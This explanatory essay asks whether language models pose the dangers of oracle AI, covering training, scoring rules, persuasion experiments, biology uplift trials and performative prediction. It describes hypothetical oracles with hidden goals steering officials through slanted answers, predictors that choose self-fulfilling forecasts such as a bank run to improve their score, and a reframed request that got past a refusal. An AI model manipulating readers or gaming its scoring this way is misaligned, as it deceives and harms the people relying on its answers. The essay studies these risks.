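# Large language models as oracle systems: do predictive text models pose the dangers of oracle AI?

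## What is an oracle AI, and what is a predictive text model?

An oracle AI is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. It controls no machines and spends no money. A person asks it a question, reads the answer and decides what to do. Researchers proposed the idea as a way to get some use out of a system more intelligent than people without letting it act on the world directly, and they have argued for well over a decade about how safe it would be. Nobody has built an oracle that powerful. The closest existing systems are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and people mostly use it to answer questions.

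Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an oracle as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions", and later writers use this definition. They saw no strong reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level. A system far beyond that level would have great power over the future and would use it to pursue whatever goals it had ended up with, even flawed ones. Giving such a system the right goals had already proved much harder than people expected. An oracle avoids some of this difficulty because even a badly designed one can act only through a human reader. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous, since a clever enough one could manipulate the person asking. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, add that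 an oracle could help researchers work out how to build safe systems of other kinds.

LessWrong's community encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Nick Bostrom. In the theory of computation, "oracle" already meant an imaginary black box that instantly solves some problem, even one that no real computer could solve. A reader of another online encyclopedia entry, Arbital's *Oracle*, made the fair complaint that the two uses clash, but the name has stuck.

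### Oracles, tools and agents

An oracle is defined by what it can do to the world, whereas an agent is defined by how it picks its outputs. An agent selects them to bring about some outcome. A system can be both, such as a machine in a sealed room that chooses each answer for its effect on the reader. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Grace's notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed that an oracle might be either a rational agent with no outlet except its answers or a mere tool.

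The idea of a tool AI owes much to Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His 2012 essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* criticised a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. It has no goal that tricking the driver would serve. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity, given the data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, along with the likely side effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky complained that writers on oracles, including Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, assumed an oracle would be an agent trapped in a box.

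Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had already replied to suggestions of this sort in a passage that Grace quotes. He argued that a powerful answerer needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to gather knowledge and pick the right answer out of an enormous number of wrong ones. This shows that a good answerer has to search, but it leaves open what the search is for. A system can search for the true answer or for the answer that will move the reader in some direction, and only the second kind of system is an agent in the sense used here. Karnofsky's picture also has a weakness. Programmers wrote Google Maps, so they can separate the calculating from the acting, but nobody writes the inside of a neural network line by line, and a developer cannot simply open one up and delete the step where it acts.

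Limited oracles, such as pocket calculators, have existed for a long time. Sarma and Hay use the term "domain-specific oracle" for a component that handles queries in a single field. Their main example is the computer algebra system, which computes integrals and solves equations. Theorem provers are similar, and build proofs from formal axioms so that software can verify every step. Such a system has no information about its user, and its answers don't have to be taken on trust, so most concerns about oracles don't apply to it. However, Sarma and Hay warn that a larger, more general system could exploit flaws in a component like this.

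They also considered question-answering products such as IBM's Watson and Wolfram Alpha, but judged them poorly suited to studying oracles. The products were built too differently from one another, and their designs seemed unlikely to last. That view was reasonable in 2017, but one family of designs has since taken over most question answering.

### How a language model is made

The LessWrong entry divides goal-free oracles into question-answerers, advisors that recommend what people should do, and predictors that use a body of data to assign probabilities to future data. A language model starts out as a predictor.

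Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers in other fields, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given the beginning of a text, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

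Pretraining, the first stage, compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the next word was "participants", the loss is −ln(0.08), or about 2.5. If the model had given that word 16%, the loss would have been about 1.8. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. One openly published training set, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, about 85% of them from a public archive of web pages. To write text, the software draws a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

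This stage produces a base model, which post-training then turns into something people can use. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of good responses to instructions. Preference tuning rewards responses that people prefer, or that a second network predicts they would prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, such as sums or code, and makes the successful attempts more likely.

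Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. When Verma measured the effect of reinforcement learning on a modest budget, first-attempt accuracy rose by about two percentage points, while the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. The reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable at things it could already do.

Finally, developers often put the model inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model a search engine or other tools, lets it make several attempts and sets a procedure for it to follow.

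### One question, three systems

Suppose that someone asks, "Will country X hold an election this year?"

A base model may well respond to a question with another question, because quiz questions in its training text are usually followed by more quiz questions. To get a forecast, the user has to write the start of a document in which a forecast would come next, such as a newspaper article that breaks off after "the chance that the vote goes ahead this year is". The model then supplies probabilities for what such an article would contain. If journalists tend to exaggerate the risk of a postponement, a perfect predictor of journalism will exaggerate it too. It is also unclear which year "this year" refers to, because the training text comes from many years and stops at a cutoff date. Barolo notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a cutoff of September 2024.

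A chat assistant answers the question. It might reply that country X has scheduled a parliamentary election for October and that some parties want a delay. Fine-tuning made a reply of this form likely, and preference tuning favoured the version that raters would prefer. Raters grade the reply when they read it, possibly months before anyone knows whether the vote took place. The grade therefore does not depend on the outcome, and a clear, confident answer can score higher than a more accurate one.

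In a scaffolded forecaster, by contrast, software has the model list what it needs to find out, such as what the constitution requires, whether the electoral commission has set a date, and how often past governments have postponed elections. The software runs the searches, feeds the results back to the model for an estimate, repeats the whole procedure a few times, and averages the estimates into one probability, say 0.8.

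What that number is optimised for depends on how the model was trained. If the model is an ordinary assistant, the scaffold gives it fresher information and a format, but its training still favoured pleasing answers. Developers can also train the model on past questions with known outcomes, rewarding it for correct answers. Verma's search agent shows why this could matter. After fine-tuning on thousands of expert examples, the agent ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate searching but not to judge when another search was worthwhile. Rewards for correct answers can teach that judgement, if they measure correctness well. In one of Verma's runs, however, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

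### How to score a forecast

Rewarding good forecasts requires a way to grade a probability such as 80%, which no single outcome can prove right or wrong. One test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if country X votes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

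Now suppose that 0.8 is what the forecaster really believes, and consider what it should report. If it reports 0.8, its expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Reporting certainty gives 0.20, and a noncommittal 0.5 gives 0.25. In general, a forecaster that believes p and reports q expects a score of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and this is lowest when q equals p. A scoring rule under which the true belief is the best report is called proper. Some natural-looking rules lack the property. If the grade were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, an honest 0.8 would expect 0.32 and a report of certainty would expect 0.20, so the rule would pay forecasters to exaggerate. The guarantee also has a condition attached, which is that the forecaster cannot affect the event.

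A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing much. Suppose eight out of ten countries vote this year. A forecaster who gives every country a probability of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. Another forecaster, who knows which eight will vote and gives them 1 and the other two 0, is just as well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.

The pretraining loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, is also a proper scoring rule, so base models are trained to give accurate probabilities. But these are probabilities for the next token of a document, and the election affects the score only as far as the document reflects it.

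### Three measures of how oracle-like a system is

It is more useful to ask how oracle-like a system is than whether it is an oracle, and the answer has three parts that vary separately.

One difference between question-answering systems is how good their answers could be and how wide a range of subjects they could cover. A calculator covers only arithmetic, while the oracle that people worried about in 2012 would answer questions on nearly every subject better than its users could.

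Another question is whether the system reports what it believes. "Belief" here means the probability that the system's own processing of the evidence supports, and it implies nothing about an inner life. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets a strict standard, under which a predictor is honest if its outputs are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so that they depend on the data and the model's starting assumptions and never on the effects of the answer. An honest predictor can still be mistaken. Language models can fall short of this standard in at least two ways, which Bengio and colleagues trace to pretraining, which teaches a model to imitate what people write, and to human feedback, which rewards it for its effect on the people who grade it. Bengio and colleagues suspect that both also give models goals that no designer chose,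 a much larger and disputed claim.

The remaining measure is whether the system does anything besides answer questions. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls an oracle "agentic" when it directs its own work towards a goal, deciding what to look up and when to stop, or when it has access to an environment that it can inspect and change. This can be hard for users to see, since they get a response either way. It is also a matter of degree. A forecaster that only reads web pages does little beyond answering, and Karnofsky was willing to let a tool collect data through a fixed set of safe actions. An assistant that sends emails and runs code on other people's computers does much more.

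A theorem prover does well on every criterion for an oracle except breadth of knowledge. The boxed agent of the 2012 debate knows a great deal and only answers questions, but its answers may not match what it believes. A base model can also know a great deal and only produce text, but that text is a guess at what some writer would have said, and the writer may have been wrong or lying.

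## How could a system that only answers questions do harm?

An answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's case against oracles starts from this fact, since a system that can only talk can still get things done if people do them for it. Their argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system chooses its answers to serve some goal, and the goal differs from what its users want.
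2. Answers change what their readers do.
3. The system can predict readers' responses well enough to pick answers that serve its goal.

Therefore the system can pursue its goal through its readers, and taking away its other means of acting does not stop it.

Suppose a finance ministry asks an oracle which of ten plans for rescuing a failing bank would cost least. Suppose also that training has left the oracle with a goal of its own, such as maximising the amount of computing hardware in the world. Two of the plans cost almost the same, and one of them would keep a large builder of data centres in business. The oracle names that one. The answer is close enough to the truth that no auditor would object, but after several hundred such answers, the ministry's policy has moved far in a direction that nobody there chose.

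This argument depends mostly on the premise that the oracle has a goal. A weather forecast changes what millions of people do, and the forecaster can predict many of those changes, but this is harmless because the forecaster considers only the evidence about the weather. If the ministry's oracle had no goal, it might still predict which plan favoured data centres, but that wouldn't affect its answer. Manipulation therefore needs an agent with a goal, but the goal can be modest. A system that picks whatever answer will get a good rating from the reader is already manipulating people on a small scale when it flatters them.

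An oracle with a goal could cause a catastrophe by manipulating its readers only if they control something important, they can't check its answers some other way, and it goes undetected for as long as its plan takes.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined several ways to prevent this and found the results discouraging. They thought developers should always isolate an oracle physically, but that isolation would never be enough, because an oracle is useful only if its answers get out. They considered shaping the oracle's goals more promising, but thought researchers understood too little about AI motivation to rely on that method. They still valued confinement because it makes many of the other methods work better. But confinement lasts only as long as the owners maintain it, and they have commercial reasons to let a useful oracle act.

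### How well can language models persuade?

Researchers can test the premises about readers without knowing whether language models have goals, because they can put a goal in the model's instructions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

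In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Compared with that group, ordinary crowd workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, the top performers in a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, had spent about eight paid hours on research and could win £1,000.

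Coaching didn't help the debaters much. They spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, and improved by a single point, which could have been chance. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how much it persuaded people, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

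In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

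Everyone in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation on a set topic. A manipulative oracle would have to persuade people less openly, while answering questions about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to that. They built a chatbot service, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them unknowingly used a version instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The others kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

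Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, this comes to 1 percentage point for the covert argument, which is within the margin of error, and 21 points for the open conversation.

Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added suggestions for economic topics to the home page. But the people who did see the arguments barely changed their views either. Velez and colleagues suggest that a few sentences in an answer about something else are much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. In a separate test, both models shifted opinion on basic income a great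 deal in a single direct conversation. Users of the covert version also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A determined company could probably shift opinion more, since the instructions were deliberately restrained and nobody had trained the models to persuade.

Answers clearly do persuade readers, at least when the readers are discussing the matter. The evidence that models can predict individual readers is much weaker. The models that beat the debaters seem to have won by volume, which takes no special insight into the other person, and the models that had to be subtle persuaded hardly anyone. But an official who consults an oracle, unlike the chatbot users, asks about the decision at hand, so every question gives the model the opening that rarely came up in the field experiment. The official may also act the same day, in which case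 it hardly matters that the effect would have faded by the following spring. In both studies the researchers set the goal, so the results don't show whether a model would have one of its own.

### Confident wrong answers

The persuasion experiments also point to a danger that exists even if the system has no goal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell when a persuader was wrong. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. People would be just as unlikely to resist false claims that a system made by mistake.

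If most hospitals in a country used the same model to check prescriptions, and the model gave a confident but wrong answer about how a new drug interacts with a common one, the mistake would reach all of those hospitals in the same week. A pharmacist who made the same mistake would harm only a few patients. An error becomes a catastrophe when many people, or a few very powerful ones, rely on one system for something serious and have no independent check that would reveal the mistake in time.

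The best reply is that ordinary mistakes don't serve a goal. They occur wherever the training was weak, and many are harmless or easy to notice, whereas a manipulator picks the falsehoods that most help its goal and tries to hide them. Developers can also estimate how often a model is wrong by asking it questions with known answers. This reply is strong for prescriptions, because errors make patients ill and doctors investigate. It is weaker for judging whether an unusual missile warning is genuine, because there are few past cases to test the model on and there may be no chance to correct a mistake.

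### Plans with side effects that nobody checked

An answer can also be correct and still leave out something important. Suppose a government asks for the cheapest way to end malaria in a river basin within five years, and the oracle produces a plan several hundred pages long. The plan works, but it also wipes out the insects that the river's fish eat, and the fishery collapses. The government hadn't asked for the fish to be protected, and a plan that protected them would have cost more.

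Asking for the cheapest plan that meets a list of requirements causes trouble because the system will save money on whatever the list leaves out. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) mentions two theoretical studies of this effect, in which optimising for the things people can measure drives the unmeasured ones to a minimum. The oracle doesn't need a goal of its own for this to happen, because the government supplies the goal when it asks for the cheapest plan. The oracle only answers a factual question about which plan would meet the requirements at the lowest cost, and it would give the same answer if the government were certain to throw the plan away.

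This route leads to catastrophe only if the plan is too complicated for its readers to work through, its worst effects are large and hard to reverse, and people carry out most of the plan before they notice them. A tool like the one Karnofsky described would list the likely side effects along with the plan. The government could also ask what the plan would do to the river, and an honest oracle would tell it.

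Asking an oracle about specific side effects works for the ones people think of. A list of all the side effects of a five-year plan would be too long to read, and picking out the important ones requires judging what people value, which is close to the problem researchers hoped an oracle would let them avoid. Trying the plan on one small tributary first is probably a better safeguard, where a small trial is possible.

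### True answers for people who intend harm

Even a complete and correct answer is dangerous if the person asking means to do harm with it. The usual example is someone who wants to start an epidemic, lacks the training and asks an oracle for help. Confining the oracle doesn't prevent this, because the harmful information is in the answers it has to be able to give. Restricting it to "yes" and "no" doesn't prevent this either, because a patient user can ask whether the first bit of a program is a 1, then ask about the second, and so on until they have the whole program.

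A system's answers could help an attacker cause a catastrophe only if information is what the attacker lacks and a few people who have it could do enormous damage. Sceptics reply that most would-be attackers lack laboratory skills rather than information. People learn these skills by practice, and text gives a beginner only limited help.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. One of the researchers explained why they ran the trial in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether that would help a novice in the laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates,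 and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models of summer 2025 without their safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, which was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

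Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) had expected completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. In November 2026 a team from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a study of the participants' conversations with those models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models often gave wrong advice, and that on one task only about half of the AI users who requested materials went on to use an approach that could have worked. Some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill may therefore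 have been due to the models' mistakes, several of which models from 2026 no longer make. This considerably weakens the sceptics' reply, because wrong answers were part of what held the novices back in 2025, and that protection disappears as the answers improve.

Other evidence suggests that the effect depends heavily on the kind of work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory result with a study of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

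Evidence on the newest models is scarce. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which novices planned, on paper only, how to reconstruct a virus, to test whether the company's Beam model helped them more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The study found no significant difference, but with only 20 participants it was very unlikely to detect one.

Better laboratory results would not increase the risk of an epidemic by the same factor, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, money and a motive. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement with AI, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Although that increase is smaller than the improvement in the laboratory, doubling the risk of an outbreak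 would still be very bad.

### Whom should an oracle serve?

An oracle can't reliably help only people with good intentions, because it usually can't tell who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues give an everyday example with Claude Opus 5.5. When they asked it for ways to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. When they wrote that a coworker might be trying to make them unhappy and that they wanted to be prepared, it listed tactics to watch for, which a bully could also use.

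Mattsson and colleagues proved that, in one class of conflicts, an oracle that is as helpful as possible cannot give an answer that helps only the defender. They model the conflict as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Both players know the rules but may lack the computing power to work out their best strategies. The oracle has enough power, but its advice is public, so both players can read it.

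A small game shows how the advice leaks. A guard can watch one of two buildings, and a burglar can break into one. The first building contains goods worth 3 and the second goods worth 1, and the burglar gets nothing from a guarded building. The guard's best strategy is to choose at random, watching the first building three-quarters of the time. The burglar can then expect 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 from the first building and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from the second, so neither is the better target. The burglar's best strategy is to try the first building with a probability q that makes the guard's expected loss the same for either choice. The guard loses 1 − q on average by watching the first building and 3q by watching the second, so q = 1/4.

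A game with two buildings is easy to solve, but in a game with thousands of options, the slow part is finding out which of them belong in the best strategies. The defender's best strategy shows which options these are, so the attacker only has to solve a set of linear equations like the one above, which is comparatively easy. This proves the theorem that if everyone receives the same advice, and the advice always lets the defender find the best defence, it always lets the attacker find the best attack too. The proof assumes that the attacker can compute anything the defender can, and can solve equations of this kind. The result matters only where the attacker could not have found the best attack unaided, and standard conjectures about computation imply that such games exist.

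The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it covers an oracle that is maximally helpful in every game and leaves open how much safer a slightly less helpful one could be. Also, a guard who follows the oracle's advice loses 0.75 on average whatever the burglar does. The burglar's new knowledge therefore hurts only the guards who never consulted the oracle or couldn't follow its advice, though in practice there could be many of them.

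Sometimes the oracle's advantage is knowing a fact rather than being able to do a calculation. Suppose a defender and a rival each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if they choose the same place. With no information, each expects half. If only the defender learns where the treasure is, the defender expects three-quarters, but if the oracle announces the place publicly, both go there and each gets half. Public advice is worthless to the defender in this game. In other games, the oracle can help by announcing only the facts that favour the defender. In one that Mattsson and colleagues construct, selective announcements raise the defender's expected share from a half to three-quarters, while full disclosure leaves it at a half.

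Being selective about what an oracle reveals can backfire, because silence is informative too. An oracle might announce a defender's strength whenever the defender is strong, to scare off attackers. An attacker who hears nothing can then work out that the defender is weak, and attacks in force. In one non-zero-sum example, the defender's average payoff is 2 without the oracle and −3.5 with it, even though the oracle is honest and meant to help the defender.

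Developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion in two main ways. One is to find out who is asking. Developers already give some of their most capable models only to approved organisations at first, and a model could also screen its users with questions that a genuine target could easily answer. But attackers will then imitate defenders whenever the advice is worth the effort. The other way is to make the advice slightly worse for everyone, but that would give customers a reason to switch to a competitor that doesn't.

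Even an oracle that could identify exactly who was asking could not always determine whom to help. A warning about an attack can be self-fulfilling if it provokes the attack. And Mattsson and colleagues point out that advice good enough to protect a defender may also let the defender sabotage the attacker, which would reverse their roles.

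## Can a forecast change what it predicts, and would an accuracy-seeking system exploit that?

Forecasts often influence what they predict, and a warning that provokes the attack it warns of is an extreme case. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a lender charges a high interest rate to a borrower it considers likely to default, and the larger repayments make default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, mentions traffic predictions, which can send so many drivers down the recommended road that they jam it.

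A forecast can help cause the event it predicts. According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a bank run. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay all its depositors at once. If enough of them believe it will fail, they rush to withdraw their money, and even a sound bank fails.

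This matters for oracles because proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecaster cannot affect the event. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules still relies on it. An oracle that investors and governments trusted would violate the assumption whenever it predicted their behaviour.

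### A question with two correct answers

Suppose that announcing a probability p for an event makes the event's true probability f(p). The announcement is then correct only if p = f(p). Such a p is a fixed point of f, here also called a self-consistent forecast.

At least one self-consistent forecast exists if small changes in the announcement produce only small changes in the true probability. The graph of f(p) against p is then an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, used a general version of this argument to show that a forecaster can publish a correct prediction even though people react to it.

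If people's reactions change abruptly when the forecast crosses some value, there may be no correct forecast. For example, Perdomo and colleagues describe an event that is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong, and a developer who kept retraining the model on the latest outcome would get forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

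There can also be several correct forecasts, which is the more worrying case for oracles. Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank this month. If the estimate is below 0.3, readers ignore it and the true chance is 0.10. If it is 0.3 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 0.98. Both 0.10 and 0.98 are self-consistent, so the forecast is correct whichever number the oracle announces, and its forecasts will look perfectly calibrated to anyone who checks them later.

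But the two forecasts don't get the same score. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) plus the squared error, and a self-consistent forecast has no error:

- announcing 0.10 gives 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- announcing 0.98 gives 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

Lower scores are better, so a system that seeks the best score announces 0.98, and the bank almost certainly fails. Any announcement of 0.72 or more, even if inexact, has a better expected score than the honest and harmless 0.10.

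With the numbers reversed, the chance of a run is 0.02 if readers stay calm and 0.90 if they panic. Announcing 0.02 scores 0.0196 and announcing 0.90 scores 0.09, so the same system announces 0.02, which keeps readers calm, and the bank survives. A malicious system would have caused the run in both cases, but this one picks whichever outcome is closer to certain, because the depositors' savings don't affect its score.

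### The two arrows behind the incentive

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) presents a way to find incentives like this without needing numerical values, using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a question-answering system, the diagram contains the query, the answer, the state of the world and the reward. The answer depends on the query and affects the state of the world, because people read it. The reward depends on all three, because the system earns it when its answer turns out to be correct.

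Everitt and colleagues' test begins by deleting from the diagram any information that couldn't improve the system's decision. If a path of arrows then leads from some part of the diagram to the reward, the system could, for at least some choice of numbers, earn more if that part were different. An arrow leads from the state of the world to the reward, so the system has an incentive to change the world. Another arrow leads from the system's answer to the state of the world, so it can do so through its answer. Their example is a respected system whose prediction that a company will go bankrupt scares off the investors the company depends on.

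A system can gain from influencing what it predicts only if its answers affect the world and those effects change its score. A system that forecasts eclipses might score better if the moon moved more regularly, but its answers can't move the moon. A system with a fixed reward may change the world a great deal by answering, but it gains nothing from doing so. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, ensures that the two conditions never hold at the same time.

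The test finds incentives that could exist, so it can overestimate them, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the system chooses its answers to maximise the reward and takes every arrow into account when doing so, which a predictor might not do.

### Three kinds of predictor

The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, classifies predictors by which consequences of their answers they take into account. Three of these types behave very differently in the bank example.

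If a predictor maximises its accuracy over time, its choice of answer today depends partly on how that answer will affect later questions. Suppose that a run would lead the government to guarantee all deposits, which would make banks much easier to predict, so that the system's error on each of its next ten questions would be 0.01 instead of 0.09. Causing the run then gives a total error of about 0.12, against 0.99 for leaving the bank alone. The predictor would cause the run even if today's two errors were reversed, because adding 0.07 to its error today would reduce its later error by 0.80. If a run would instead lead to years of confusion, the predictor would protect the bank. Its plans can extend as far into the future as its questions do, and they needn't involve getting better at answering, since a system that minimises its total error does best if nobody asks it anything again.

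Rubi and Johannes call a predictor "myopic" if it optimizes only the score of its present answer. Such a predictor outputs 0.98 in the original example and 0.02 in the reversed one. Because events after the month ends don't affect that score, it would never give a bad answer today to get easier questions tomorrow, which rules out most long-term scheming. But it still has an incentive to manipulate its readers whenever their reaction affects the event it is predicting.

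A consequence-blind predictor ignores the effects of its own answer when choosing it. It estimates the chance of a bank run from evidence such as the bank's accounts and the mood of depositors, and reports the estimate. If the estimate is 0.10, it announces 0.10 and is right. If the accounts look worse and the estimate is 0.35, it announces 0.35, and readers panic, which raises the true chance to 0.98. So a consequence-blind predictor can still cause a bank run, and its forecast will then be badly wrong. But it has no reason to prefer a run. It wouldn't change its answer to make the run more predictable, or look for a number or wording that would set off a panic.

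The problem is more complicated if the predictor represents the newspaper as publishing an oracle's forecasts but doesn't identify that oracle as itself. To estimate the chance of a run, it then has to predict what the oracle will announce, which depends on what the oracle predicts, and so on. Rubi and Johannes think a sophisticated predictor might resolve this by settling on a self-consistent forecast. Nobody could say in advance which one, but at least the predictor wouldn't have selected it to improve its own score.

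Rubi and Johannes fear that a predictor could do enormous damage by choosing between self-consistent forecasts, because life is chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones with no people left in them. But they also give a reason to expect less damage from a myopic predictor. It can influence the world only through people who have heard the forecast, and people who hear that an action will end badly for them usually don't take it. Most self-consistent forecasts should therefore look good to their readers. The exceptions arise in situations where everyone loses if everyone acts, but each person does better by acting once the others do. Examples include bank runs, stock market crashes, and wars that start because each side expects the other to attack.

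### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

In the bank example, the forecast with the best score is at least true, but only because of the numbers chosen. The readers' reaction is constant on either side of 0.3, so changing the forecast slightly has no effect on the bank and only makes the forecast less accurate. When the true probability changes smoothly with the announced forecast, the forecast with the best score is usually false.

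Suppose that the only self-consistent forecast for some event is 0.7, and that every 10 percentage points added to the forecast raise the true chance by 2.5 points. An honest forecaster announces 0.7 and expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If it announces 0.8 instead, the true probability rises to 0.725, and the expected score is

0.725 × 0.275 + (0.8 − 0.725)² = 0.205

which is better. Exaggeration works because the penalty for an error is its square, so a small error costs almost nothing, while the benefit of pushing the event closer to certainty grows in proportion to the push. The incentive therefore exists even when there is only one self-consistent forecast to choose.

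A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster's true belief is the only best report when the forecaster has no influence on the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for any such rule and any self-consistent forecast short of complete certainty, readers could react in a way that makes a different forecast score better. If the rule is smooth and the readers' reaction is a randomly chosen smooth function, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being self-consistent, except possibly when it assigns some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

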